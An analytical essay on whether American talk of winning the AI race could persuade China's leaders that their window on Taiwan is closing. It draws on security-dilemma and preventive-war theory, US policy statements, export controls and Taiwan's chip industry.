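# American talk of AI dominance and the risk that Beijing sees a closing window on Taiwan

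## What are the security dilemma and the closing window, and why does Taiwan come into them?

American officials who say the United States must win the race for artificial intelligence (AI) may be speaking mainly to Congress or voters, but officials in Beijing hear them too. Chinese officials have to work out whether the United States is about to become much stronger, what it would do with that strength, and how long China has to respond. Their answers could affect the chance of a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own. One firm there, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Some analysts fear that American talk of dominance could persuade China's leaders that time is running out, while others expect it to deter them.

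Much of the talk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions vary, and the policy researchers Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, call the term loosely defined but use it in roughly this sense. Many of the speakers believe the first country to build AGI could gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could neither resist that country nor catch up. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar" when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, said that neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other develop such an advantage.

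### The security dilemma

The worry about such talk draws on an early Cold War idea called the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) started from the fact that countries, like any groups with no common authority above them, have to look after their own safety. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives everyone more reason for alarm, even if nobody wants a war. Herz thought this dilemma was as old as history.

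In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He observed that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but governments can seldom protect themselves without alarming other countries. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. Even when a government has good intentions, its rivals have to allow for future governments, which it cannot bind.

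Jervis's answer depended on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Where defence is stronger, a threatened country can restore its safety with a smaller buildup than the one that alarmed it, so each round of arming is smaller than the last and the arms race levels off. Where offence is stronger, whoever strikes first may win quickly, and a crisis can push even a frightened, unambitious government into attacking.

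The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A fortress is recognisably defensive because it cannot occupy a neighbour's territory. Jervis also applied the distinction to nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles could hit the other side's missiles in a surprise attack or its cities in retaliation, so a government that built more of them for its own protection also threatened its rival's missiles. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not be used against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

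Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. In the most dangerous, offence has the advantage and is indistinguishable from defence, so peaceful governments buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike early. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that offence had the advantage. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, so peaceful governments can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and others can infer an aggressor's plans from the weapons it buys.

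Offensive and defensive uses of advanced AI are hard to tell apart. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe how the Chinese army is working on AI for autonomous weapons systems, operational planning and battlefield simulation, while Chinese companies apply the technology to commercial products. A rival cannot easily tell which of these uses a new data centre is meant for. It is much less clear whether AGI would favour attack over defence. But the claim that the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage implies that coming second would be a disaster, and Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited in this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

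Leaders act on what they believe, so talk can change how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis argued this about nuclear "superiority". If either side thinks that having more missiles matters, it does matter in bargaining, because the side with more will expect the other to give way. He thought that neutral and allied governments, and to a lesser extent the Soviet leadership, took their views on this largely from the American debate. American officials could therefore reduce the political value of a larger Soviet arsenal by consistently saying that the extra missiles were a waste of money. He assumed that both sides could still retaliate after an attack, which might not hold if one side had a decisive advantage in AI. Even so, his argument is a reason to take public statements about AI seriously, because foreign governments learn from them.

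### Two models with opposite advice

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* set out two models of what a government should do about a rival it distrusts. An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describes how each one leads to war.

In the spiral model, a government threatens its rival, believing that threats will improve the rival's behaviour. But the rival mainly wants security, and the threats frighten or anger its leaders, who widen their aims or become readier to use force. The first government concludes that it was too mild and makes stronger threats, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. Under this model, the first government should conciliate its rival instead.

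In the deterrence model, the rival wants gains, and the mistake is to make concessions. The rival's leaders infer that threats work, so they demand more. When the conceding government finally decides to stand firm, the rival's leaders think it is bluffing, go too far and set off the war that the concessions were meant to avoid. The remedy in this model is strength and visible resolve.

The two camps give opposite advice because they assume different adversaries. Jervis later wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that their heated argument is less about theory than about what the other state wants. Someone who thinks China's leaders chiefly fear American domination will see a speech about AI supremacy as a provocation, while someone who thinks they are waiting for a chance to seize Taiwan will see it as a useful warning. Citing theory can't settle which of them is right, and a state's intentions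 are hard to establish even decades later with the archives open.

The handout's tests for choosing between the models give mixed results for Taiwan. Firmness is more dangerous when the other side sincerely believes its claim is legitimate, as China's leaders do. But concessions are more dangerous when the other side is strong, because its leaders will credit their own threats for the result, and when what is conceded would make it stronger, as the chip plants might if they survived in working order.

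Jervis tended to think that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. They know their own intentions are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting Chinese hostility, and so did not revise their assumption that China knew it was not under threat.

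But rising tension does not by itself show that the spiral model is right. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s, with plenty of misunderstanding on both sides, but Jervis judged that the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than allow it. The dispute over Taiwan could be similar, in which case clearer communication would not resolve it.

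### The closing window

Strategists say a window is closing when a leader comes to believe that acting later will be harder than acting now, or that waiting will do more harm.

A leader may act either to seize an opportunity or to avoid a loss. Chinese planners might see an opportunity in an American government absorbed by the 2028 presidential election, but letting it pass would leave China no worse off than before. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, they would expect waiting to leave them weaker every year. American statements about AI supremacy are relevant mostly to this fear of loss.

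Jervis (1988) gives reasons to think that fear of loss leads to war more often than hope of gain does. Losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. Voters and rivals at home are quicker to turn on a government that gives something up than on one that fails to expand. Leaders also tend to expect one loss to lead to others. A government can therefore choose war even when its chances of winning are poor. Japan's leaders overestimated their chances in 1941, but in Jervis's view they did not need to expect victory to attack, because peace required giving up control of China, which they thought amounted to giving up national survival.

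A preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". He distinguishes prevention from pre-emption, in which a government expects an imminent attack and tries to strike first. He uses "preventive war" only for military force and treats covert action as an alternative to it.

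Levy argues that the temptation grows with the size of the expected shift in power, and grows further if the shift looks permanent. A fast shift adds to it, because it leaves less time to build up arms, find allies or reach a settlement, and because leaders may read the pace as a sign of how far the rival will eventually pull ahead. Technological breakthroughs can produce the sudden jumps in strength that leaders fear, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of MIT lecture notes, adds that windows make diplomacy harder, because leaders hurry their negotiations and give little weight to promises from a rival who will soon be strong enough to break them. That makes it difficult to offer assurance, a credible promise that a state will not suffer the threatened harm if it holds back.

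But most declines in power do not end in preventive war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy also notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones whose lead is growing, with Japan in 1941 as the important exception. China's military build-up has shifted the balance around Taiwan in its favour, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, while in August 2025 most analysts put it narrowly behind the United States in AI. China is hard to place in this scheme because its leaders could feel that they were gaining militarily but losing ground in AI.

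Leaders also see windows that do not exist. Van Evera's notes describe windows as "common in perception, rare in reality", and in *Causes of War* he blames such mistaken beliefs for many modern wars. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. Beijing could still start a war over Taiwan because it wrongly believed its window was closing.

### Why Taiwan matters twice over

Taiwan was important in Chinese politics long before the AI race. The Chinese Communist Party teaches that China's rise will be complete only when the mainland "reunifies" with the island, and it has staked its legitimacy on achieving this. For decades Beijing has pursued what it calls peaceful reunification, using threats and coercion but stopping short of full-scale war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute this restraint to the prospect that American forces would defend the island and to Beijing's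 belief that pressure might eventually bring the Taiwanese to accept a political settlement. The Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, which weakens that belief and creates a closing window that does not depend on AGI.

Chips became a factor later. American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful AI processors, and TSMC manufactures them. As of August 2025, TSMC was the only company making chips at the scale and precision that the most advanced AI models require, and it made the vast majority of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan. It opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 and has committed more than $100 billion to further American facilities. But the Arizona plant still had to send chips back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the finished pieces into a working processor. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely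 to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls, and the Trump administration had relaxed some of them by August 2025. Observers had long spoken of Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that China would not risk a war that cut off its own supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the controls weaken this shield and could make Taiwan a target, although they expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration.

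Discussions of timing usually focus on 2027. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has reportedly told the armed forces to be capable of taking Taiwan by force by that year "if necessary", in the words of The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. officials see Chinese attack before 2028 as increasingly unlikely* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. An order to be ready gives Xi the option to attack without committing him to it. He could hold that option for years, use it to put pressure on Taiwan, or never use it.

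The Americans also have a 2027 date, which adds to the confusion. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years, and the period became known as the "Davidson window". General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces were still working towards that date. According to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), Clark called it a deadline for American preparedness, not a forecast of war.

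American officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited delays to China's military preparations caused by anti-corruption campaigns, and Beijing's hopes for a friendlier government after Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought China might consider force if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party won that election again.

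## What have American officials and AI companies said about dominance?

American officials and AI executives have talked for years about winning an AI race with China, but they mean different things by it. Some have set dominance as a goal, while others have launched government programmes, predicted that AGI would decide the race, or said openly that they want to slow China down. An analyst in Beijing who treated all these statements as one message would misread many of them.

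Political scientists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that people can make without losing anything, whether or not they mean it. A costly signal is one that someone insincere would hesitate to send. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments send costly signals. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for instance on building weapons. Or they can tie their own hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to defend an ally, and lose something only if they break it.

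Statements that don't commit the speaker to anything still carry some information, particularly when the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener. A senator who warns a Washington audience about Chinese AI is probably not trying to fool Beijing. But the senator may exaggerate to win votes or money at home, and foreign listeners hear that too.

### Dominance as a goal

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed an order revoking AI policies he saw as barriers to innovation. The order aimed to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House aims for AI action plan within 6 months*.

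Vice President JD Vance told governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep that lead. He also dismissed what he called hand-wringing about safety. China had sent a vice-premier to the summit.

The wording grew stronger in July, when the administration published its AI Action Plan. The first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" (quoted in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). On 23 July, Trump signed three related orders at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race" (Nextgov, *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI*, 2025). The hosts were the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress, and All-In, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts.

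The plan tied dominance largely to market share. It said that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes that passage with approval. Sacks similarly defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Chinese leaders have reasons to dislike that prospect, but China could still defend itself and remain a great power if other countries used American chips and models.

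Later documents explain "dominance" less. In the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains", a phrase broad enough to cover military power as well as trade. In another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), he attributed the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation.

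That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, at an event on export controls at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the AI contest. Senator Jim Banks, speaking at the same event, called it "a moral race", as Quaggin reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026).

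These statements commit the speakers to almost nothing. Officials have to carry out an executive order, unlike a speech, but the passages about leadership and dominance appear in opening statements of purpose, which give no instructions. Still, Trump and his officials have used this language for nearly two years, before many audiences, and a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude from the repetition that they would be reluctant to accept second place.

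### Programmes likened to the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Comparing an AI programme to it is more alarming than talking about market share, because the United States used the bomb on an enemy three weeks after first testing it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created to advise it, urged Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. According to The Washington Times (2024), the commission wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and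 data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to make the work a national priority.

The commissioners had no money to spend, so the proposal would have become a costly signal only if Congress had funded it. After the Action Plan came out, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that commissions and think tanks were still calling for an AGI Manhattan Project. By November 2025, the Trump administration had compared a different project to the Manhattan Project.

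On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the administration presents as this generation's Manhattan Project. His order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, but the mission's goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years. The Department of Energy will build a shared research platform from its national laboratories' supercomputers and decades of data from federally funded science. Scientists will use it to train scientific AI models and to build systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and run some of the research on their own.

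Genesis came with no new money. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the order relies on redeploying the department's existing resources. Some research programmes will therefore lose funding and some scientists will lose computer time. Budget cuts and departures had already strained the laboratories' staff. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the announced partners, but nobody had yet defined what they would do. The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars.

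The commission wanted a race to build AGI, systems that outperform people at everything. The Genesis order instead directs officials to choose national scientific challenges, with a stated focus on AI, quantum technology and chips, and to use the platform to work on them. The private companies trying to build AGI are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the Energy Department could match by reshuffling its budget.

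The difference is harder to see from outside the United States. AI is one of the mission's priority fields, and a system that can do research on its own might help build better AI. The administration also lists national security among the mission's aims, and the Energy Department looks after America's nuclear weapons. This is Jervis's problem of telling offensive measures from defensive ones. A Chinese planner can read that the platform is for science but cannot easily check.

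The Pentagon has done more to back its words. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security said this made the American military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". Unlike the boast, installing commercial models on classified networks takes effort and exposes the armed forces to the models' faults. The agreements also give Beijing reason to think that, if AGI comes, the American military would probably get it soon after its developers did.

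On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. He had just held a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order keeps the definition of AI already in American law, so "Super Intelligence" in a federal document covers the same software as before. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, so someone reading the term in translation might think the United States had built such a system or had resolved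 to.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to make sure America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

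Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He also said he expected oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, much as financial firms had worked out risk models with their regulators. Trump told the task force to consult consumers and religious organisations, which governments do not usually do when they are rushing to build a weapon, although its placement under the head of American intelligence suggests a security project.

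The administration's record on safety rules is also mixed. Trump has spoken both for guardrails on AI and against strong regulation of it. In the June 2026 order, he criticised burdensome regulation but also, under the heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments a 60-day deadline for work on the most advanced models, according to the text in the Federal Register. In September he and six companies signed what he called a "constitution", with standards for how the companies would police their own technology. These steps are modest, but a government willing to run any risk to reach AGI first would be unlikely to take them.

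### Claims that AGI would be decisive

Fewer speakers have said that the first country to build AGI would win for good. Their statements bear most directly on the fear of a closing window, because they imply that whoever comes second loses permanently. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission and a former Senate aide, said at a hearing on the 2024 report that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. Chinese officials could infer that an American success would put China at the same disadvantage.

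The idea had spread in the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, many in Washington policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

Two 2024 essays argued for dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of democracies build up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. As Transformer summarized the proposal, authoritarian countries would then either become liberal democracies in return for a share of AI's economic benefits or face a militarily superior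 alliance. The Chinese Communist Party would therefore have to choose between giving up its rule and living under threat.

Trump's advisers disagreed about this. Sacks took the danger of a decisive advantage seriously, but his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Sacks's own definition of victory depended on selling American technology abroad, which makes little sense if the contest will end once somebody builds AGI. Perhaps he believed that a decisive advantage was possible but doubted that it was near. It is unclear how much of this scepticism survived into the autumn of 2026, when Clayton was stressing the risk of not being first.

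The essays and the hearing remarks were weak signals of government policy, because neither Aschenbrenner nor Kuiken could commit the government to anything. How much the statements matter depends on whether officials with real power believed them, and the best evidence of that is chip policy.

### Plans to hold China back

In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking machines and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Biden administration imposed controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer recounts that by the end of Biden's term, his senior officials were telling Axios that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

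The controls are much stronger evidence than any speech that the government wants to do more than sound tough, because they cost American chip companies sales in China and require the government to police smuggling. The companies lobby against the rules, and Nvidia has called them "misguided". Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

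The signal became less clear when Trump relaxed some of the controls. In May 2025 he also rescinded a Biden rule that would have limited worldwide access to American AI technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. American Global Strategies went further and suggested that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". Letting a rival buy useful chips also helps the rival in a way the United States can't easily reverse, so it is fairly good evidence that the Trump administration did not think a race for a decisive advantage was nearly over.

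Many members of Congress instead wanted tighter limits on China's access to chips. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips remotely in foreign data centres, but by mid-May the Senate had not passed it.

The most detailed public case for slowing China came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its essay *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, described two scenarios for that year, by which time the company expected "transformative" AI to have arrived. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American labs release in 2028. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

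Anthropic based its argument on computing power, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much of it as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It said Chinese labs had stayed within months of American ones through talent, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Washington stopped the smuggling, renting and distillation, Anthropic argued, China would have less computing power and its progress would slow. The company expected America's lead to compound, because labs need computing power to discover better methods and increasingly use AI to do the research. It thought 2026 would probably be America's "breakaway opportunity", but warned that the chance might not last long.

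Other passages are more conciliatory. Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. It hoped for peaceful relations and supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it thought would go better if the United States had a large lead. It also expected such a lead to deter aggression. But these passages are not an assurance, because Anthropic also wanted democracies to be able to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and no company can promise how the American government would use its advantage.

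Anthropic risked little by publishing the essay, since it cannot change export rules and weaker Chinese competitors would help its business. The essay could still matter in Beijing because it is so specific. It gives a year and the size of the gap Anthropic wants, and explains how Washington could create that gap.

### Who was the talk for?

Apart from Vance in Paris, most of these speakers were addressing other Americans. The commission was writing for Congress, Trump signed his July 2025 orders in front of technology investors, and Mast and Banks argued for export controls at a Washington think tank. Chinese listeners still heard them. The Action Plan came out just as Shanghai was hosting the World AI Conference, and a Chinese participant there brought up the plan's first line with the American researcher Samm Sacks.

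Many of the speakers also wanted something from their own government. Transformer traces this back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

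Military contractors made a similar argument for spending. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may not have caused the increase, since defence officials had their own worries about China. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

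AI companies and investors have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 a campaign website that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and invoked it in every proposal, including those for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The policies it says it opposes include those that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

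Many of the speakers still plainly believed what they were saying. Transformer criticises the race story but accepts that some of its advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Biden's officials were not trying to attract investors when they told reporters in private that their policy was ultimately about China. Some of those who worked on the export controls had come from research on catastrophic risks, where people worried about advanced AI long before it made anyone rich. Belief and financial interest are harder to separate in Aschenbrenner's case. Soon after publishing his essay he started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others accept his forecast, but he also loses money if it is wrong, so he risks more by making it than most speakers do.

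What the speakers were asking for may matter more to Beijing than whether they were sincere. People who want money or lighter rules have a reason to describe China as close behind America or about to overtake it. American Global Strategies, which argues for deregulation, calls China "poised to take the lead". Chinese leaders who believed that would have a reason to wait, because their position would improve with time. Only the claim that America is about to gain a permanent lead would give them a reason to hurry, and before Anthropic's essay it was hard to find a prominent American company that made that claim and gave a date.

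The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic cites it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A Chinese official therefore learns little about what Washington will do next from hearing that the United States must beat China, and would learn more from what Washington lets Nvidia sell.

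## By what steps could such statements make Beijing likelier to use force against Taiwan?

American AI companies aim their warnings about China at regulators and generals in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too, as Werner (2024) pointed out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Werner argued that if those leaders accepted that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would try to catch up. If they thought they couldn't, they would have a reason to stop everyone's progress, which they could do by taking Taiwan and cutting off the supply of advanced chips. The warnings of a life-or-death contest would then have helped cause one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that if Beijing believed American companies using Taiwanese chips were close to AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

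For American talk of AI dominance to make Beijing more likely to use force against Taiwan, Chinese leaders would first have to hear it and believe it. They would then have to conclude that AGI is near and decisive, that the United States will build it first, and that China cannot catch up. Finally, they would have to judge that force would slow the Americans enough to matter, and prefer it to all options less damaging to China.

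### From hearing the talk to expecting defeat

Chinese leaders can easily learn of the statements, since most are public. If they believe them, they might believe that American officials want AI dominance, or that they are about to get it. A president's speech is fairly good evidence of what the president wants, but poor evidence of how soon engineers will deliver it.

Beijing could also misread what kind of dominance the Americans have in mind. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is largely a commercial aim, but a rival might see a military one. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), explains why by applying the security dilemma to technologies with both civilian and military uses. When outsiders can't tell the two uses apart, an aggressive government can pass off military work as civilian, and a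 peaceful government can't prove that its work is harmless. A nervous rival may then treat civilian technology as if it were already a weapon.

The technology is part of the difficulty. Governments can watch for sensitive materials such as uranium, but a chatbot and a military planning system can use the same chips and much of the same software. The more capable and general an AI model is, the more easily its owner can move it from one job to another.

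Kot adds that suspicion also depends on the country. Outsiders worry more when private companies answer to the state, because officials can press them to hand over technology. They also worry more when civilian and military industries work closely, because advances in one soon reach the other. Technology alone can't explain why Washington is less troubled by Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than by China's technological rise.

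Kot tested the idea on American export controls. After the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the United States banned arms sales to China but kept approving many dual-use exports to civilian buyers. That policy worked only if officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under Xi, China tied companies more closely to the state and adopted a strategy of "military-civil fusion", and American officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country, regardless of the buyer's intended use.

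This evidence concerns how Washington reads China, and Kot acknowledges leaving out how China reads the United States. There is some reason to expect similar suspicion in Beijing. Marxist theory treats the state under capitalism as a servant of business, and Chinese strategists studied the American defence industry closely when they designed military-civil fusion. They could easily see a military purpose in companies that put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Kot also concedes that hostility may cause both the suspicion and the controls. If so, American officials could do little to calm Beijing by using more commercial language.

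Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese intelligence to follow the technical work inside American labs, whose security is probably too weak to prevent it. Chinese leaders should therefore depend less on public rhetoric to learn how good American models are. Predicting how those models will change the balance of power is harder, and Delaney thinks Beijing could have an accurate picture of American AI and still misjudge its consequences. To predict those consequences, Chinese leaders may have little to go on except theory and what Americans tell each other.

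Espionage can also mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how analysts could miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. Talk of a race to AGI probably makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who has heard a dozen officials promise to win that race may see a large new data centre as a sign that the race is nearly over, when the company wanted it to serve more customers.

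In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders believed AGI was near, and the secrecy of Chinese politics makes it hard to find out. They name three things that could force Chinese leaders to reassess: faster progress in American labs, continued chip controls, and escalating rhetoric in Washington and Silicon Valley. Only the last of these is talk, so if Beijing did change its mind, it would be hard to say how much the talk had contributed.

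For such statements to make force likelier, Chinese leaders would have to believe both that AGI is near and that it will be decisive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND expects progress to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment stands out as the last chance to act. He sees this as a reason to doubt that a rival will panic. But he accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might act rashly.

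Chinese leaders would also have to believe they could not catch up. When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones, and China had plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. But the head of Huawei's cloud business had admitted in 2024 that China was short of computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had delayed a model for lack of it. Delaney thinks China might still expect to follow American advances quickly, perhaps by stealing models, in which case the gap would never grow large enough to be dangerous. But with fewer chips, China might not be able to compete even if it had the same models.

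*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a gap of a few months in AI could suddenly become impossible to close. If AI systems took over AI research entirely, with each generation designing the next, the country that started this "intelligence recursion" first might leave its rivals far behind.

The argument about Taiwan depends heavily on how fast such a leap would happen. If AI improves slowly, China can keep up and has less to fear, but if it improves within days, China's leaders may learn of the breakthrough too late to do anything. Delaney expects that a leap taking months to years would give them time to notice and respond. Even then, they might have time to prepare a cyberattack but not an invasion, which takes far longer.

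### Why Taiwan would be the target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the fullest account of what might follow. If Chinese leaders decide that the United States is approaching a true breakthrough and that their own efforts will not be enough, they might look for ways to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's. American companies get most of their best chips from Taiwan, so Beijing could see force against the island as its best chance to achieve both "reunification" and a more even contest in AI. To even the contest, Beijing would only need to stop the chips from reaching America, which a blockade might do. It would not need to capture the chip plants in working order.

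American efforts to end this dependence create another closing window. TSMC's Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips, a type that Nvidia uses, in 2025. As American plants take over more of the work, an attack on Taiwan will do less harm to American AI. On Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's timetable, this window could start to close around 2030. A Chinese leader who wanted to use force to set back American AI would have a reason to do it sooner.

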